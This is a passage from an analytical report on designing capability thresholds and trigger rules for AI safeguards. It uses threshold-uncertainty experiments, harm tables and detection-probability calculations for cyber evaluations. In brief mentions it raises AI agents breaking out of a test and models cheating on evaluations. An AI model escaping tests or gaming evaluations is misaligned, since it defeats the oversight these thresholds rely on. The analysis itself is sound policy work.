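| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none for certain, and 1 of 10 with a chance of 7% | 18% |

The results fit the prediction closely. Groups did fairly well when the threshold had a range of 10 chips and failed completely when the range was 20, although the average threshold was the same. So cooperation itself had something like a threshold, and it failed when uncertainty grew past that point.

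Groups that faced an uncertain threshold still did more than groups that faced only gradual harm, but they fell further short of the ideal amount. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared groups that faced only gradual harm, a threshold of 150, or a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. The groups bought an average of 49, 151 and 77 chips respectively, while the ideal amounts were 100, 150 and 200. The two kinds of threshold group appear to be the same ones as in the table.

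Better information can arrive too late to restore cooperation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, and that effect was not reliable.

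The players were students and university staff playing for small sums. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they can watch each other for years. But one careless developer could undo the efforts of the rest, whereas the players' contributions added up. The range from 4 to 8 in the opening example is also very wide by the standards of these games. Its width is 67% of its midpoint, compared with 7% for the widest range at which any group was certain to avoid the loss.

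Agreeing on a sharp line would not be enough to solve the problem for developers. The students cooperated because a group that fell one chip short of a known threshold would lose €15 per person. If the real danger lies somewhere unknown, a developer that goes slightly past an agreed line loses nothing unless someone imposes a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about climate treaties. They recommend enforcement such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

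### A single line, several levels or a continuous limit

A rule can require all safeguards at one level of capability, add them in several stages, or adjust them continuously to keep the estimated harm below a limit. Each of these rules can go wrong if the true damage function has a different shape than the designers expected.

Suppose that society will accept at most 200 units of expected harm, and that regulators use the straight line from the opening example as their estimate. Estimated harm reaches 200 at a capability of 4.8. Regulators consider four rules:

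- A late single line: safeguards that remove 80% of the harm, from a capability of 6 upwards.
- An early single line: the same safeguards, from 4.8 upwards.
- Three levels: safeguards that remove 60% of the harm from 4.8, 73% from 6 and 80% from 7. Each level is just strong enough for the top of its range.
- A continuous limit: at every capability, safeguards just strong enough to bring estimated harm down to 200.

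The table applies them to a model with a capability of 5.5.

| Rule | Harm that safeguards remove | Harm left if harm is gradual | Harm left if it jumps at 5 | Harm left if it jumps at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late single line | 0% | 375 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Early single line | 80% | 75 | 200 | 0 |
| Three levels | 60% | 150 | 400 | 0 |
| Continuous limit | 47% | 200 | 533 | 0 |

If harm is gradual, the continuous limit is the most efficient rule, because it requires only as much protection as is needed to stay within the limit. If harm has already jumped, the rule leaves the developer with safeguards designed for a 37.5% chance of a loss that is now certain. The rule still meets the limit of 200 on average, since 37.5% of 533 is 200, but the actual loss in this case is 533.

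The early single line protects best against a jump in an unexpected place, but it also places the greatest burden on developers. If the jump is at 7, they must apply strong safeguards to harmless models from 4.8 to 7. The late line places little burden on developers, but it has a 50% chance of being too late, even though it seems reasonable to put it in the middle of the range where the jump might be.

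Three levels are a compromise, and scoring errors near most of the lines have only a small effect. A model whose true capability is 6.1 but which scores 5.9 gets safeguards that remove 60% of the harm instead of 73%. Under the late single line, it would get no safeguards. A developer also has less reason to keep a score just below a line if crossing it adds only a few requirements. The drawback is that people can argue about three lines instead of one.

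A continuous limit is only as reliable as the estimate of harm behind it. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use a reference point of $1 billion in added harm a year, a figure that a California law applies to a single incident. If cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, staying below that reference point would require a developer of a model like Claude Mythos Preview to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. The limit would be 7.4% if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year and 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion. The permitted access therefore varies tenfold within the range of uncertainty for a single input.

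Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung worry that a limit on risk would tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, which is one reason they favor using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. But a risk limit has the advantage of not locking in particular safeguards before anyone knows which ones work.

Other industries use risk limits with more than one level. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Caputo and colleagues propose tiers for AI that likewise combine a harm's likelihood with its severity. They would use numbers where the evidence allows, as in cybersecurity, and detailed scenarios where numbers would be too unreliable.

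### A yes-or-no trigger with higher levels above it

The 2026 proposal by Anterola and colleagues combines a sharp first threshold with several higher ones. The lowest trigger is any full completion of AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Higher triggers cover finding and exploiting real software flaws without human help, and complete intrusions into well-defended systems. For the software-flaw trigger, they suggest CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The best models had solved about 20% of them.

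AI systems don't have to reach these levels in order. Anterola and colleagues report that a system of AI agents had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which they think meets the standard for discovery but not for intrusion into hardened targets. A single threshold for "cyber capability" could not reflect that difference.

Anterola and colleagues defend the yes-or-no line as a real change in capability that is hard to dispute, and they say it would remain valid even if their estimates of harm were wrong. This defence is sensible because harm doesn't jump at the first completion in those estimates. A shared line would also treat companies alike. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capability when it announced Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated attack more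 often than GPT-5.5. The proposed trigger would have applied to both models, although Anthropic restricted access to its model even without a formal threshold.

The trigger doesn't name a success rate, but the number of trials implicitly sets one. Anterola and colleagues would apply the trigger when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one lucky run. With their method, however, a single success is always enough. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The chance that the trigger fires is therefore the chance of at least one success, which the next table shows for independent runs.

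| True completion rate | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten runs, the trigger has about a 50% chance of firing for a model that completes the attack 6.7% of the time. With a hundred runs, it has the same chance of firing for a model that succeeds 0.7% of the time. Choosing the number of runs in effect sets a success rate threshold, so companies that use different numbers are following different rules. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number fixed and registered before the test.

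Nearly all the errors are misses, because a model that can't complete the attack won't do so by luck. A success therefore proves that the model's success rate is above zero, provided it didn't cheat. More runs reduce the misses, and even a hundred runs with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost less than $10,000.

A model can also fail because the fixed budget of 100 million tokens per attempt is too small, and criminals aren't bound by that limit. Evaluators could run a few attempts with a much larger budget as an early warning, and keep the standard budget for the trigger so that results stay comparable.

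For biology, Anterola and colleagues could only describe what a trigger should look like. It would apply if AI raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a fixed factor, such as two, and if the improvement came at the bottlenecks, such as acquiring, formulating and delivering an agent. Improvements in general knowledge wouldn't count, because models already do very well there. No existing test provides the estimates this trigger would need.

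### How often to test and how early to act

The time available for a response depends on the transition width and the pace of progress. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, if harm rises from 10% to 90% of its upper level over 5 points, the rise takes about four months. A developer that tests every six months could find almost no danger in one test and nearly the full amount in the next. To be sure of at least two tests during the rise, it would have to test every two months.

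The width of the curve's rise also determines whether a developer can safely wait for the first real harm. Suppose harm follows a logistic curve, and a developer acts only once harm has reached 10% of its upper level. The developer takes three months to notice that harm has reached this level and four more to build safeguards.

| Transition width, in index points | Harm when safeguards are ready, at 15 points a year | Harm when safeguards are ready, at 30 points a year |
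|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 84% | 99.6% |
| 15 | 59% | 95% |
| 30 | 29% | 59% |

Waiting is tolerable only if the curve is very gentle or the developer responds very quickly. Doubling the pace of progress has the same effect as halving the transition width.

If waiting is too dangerous, the trigger has to come before the harm. Let d be the lowest capability at which a model without safeguards would do intolerable harm. The latest acceptable position for the trigger is

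trigger = d − r × (I + L) − m

where r is the pace of progress, I is the time between tests, L is the time it takes to build safeguards, and m is a margin for measurement error. At 15 points a year, r is 1.25 points a month. With tests every three months and four months to build safeguards, capability can grow by 8.75 points before protection is ready. If the standard error of a test is 1 point, a margin of 1.6 points makes it 95% likely that a model at the trigger will score high enough to be noticed. The trigger therefore has to sit about 10 points below d. At twice the pace, the distance is 19 points.

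The transition width does not appear in this formula, so a steep curve doesn't require a longer head start, but it does make mistakes more harmful. If the trigger is 2 points too late and the transition is 5 points wide, harm will have risen from 10% to 39% of its upper level by the time safeguards are ready. With a width of 30 points, it will have risen to only 13%.

Capability also rises in steps as new models are released. The 16-point gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more than three times the width of a 5-point transition. The distance in the formula therefore has to cover the largest gain between two tests, unless the developer also tests models during training. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing a model's risk before training begins, based on forecasts of its capability, and again at several later points.

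A developer can also shorten the distance by holding back a model until the safeguards are ready. L then no longer matters for misuse by the public, and the trigger can sit 5 points later in the example. Waiting doesn't help against dangers that arise inside the company, such as agents that break out of a test, and it doesn't stop competitors from releasing similar models in the meantime.

This assumes that someone knows d. If the jump is equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 8, and society accepts a 5% chance of passing it unprotected, then d is 4.2, far below the midpoint of 6. The trigger must be lower still to leave time for testing and building, so it may have to be below 4, where there is no danger. If research narrowed the range to between 5.5 and 6.5, d would rise to 5.55, and developers could do without the safeguards for another 1.35 units of capability at the same risk.
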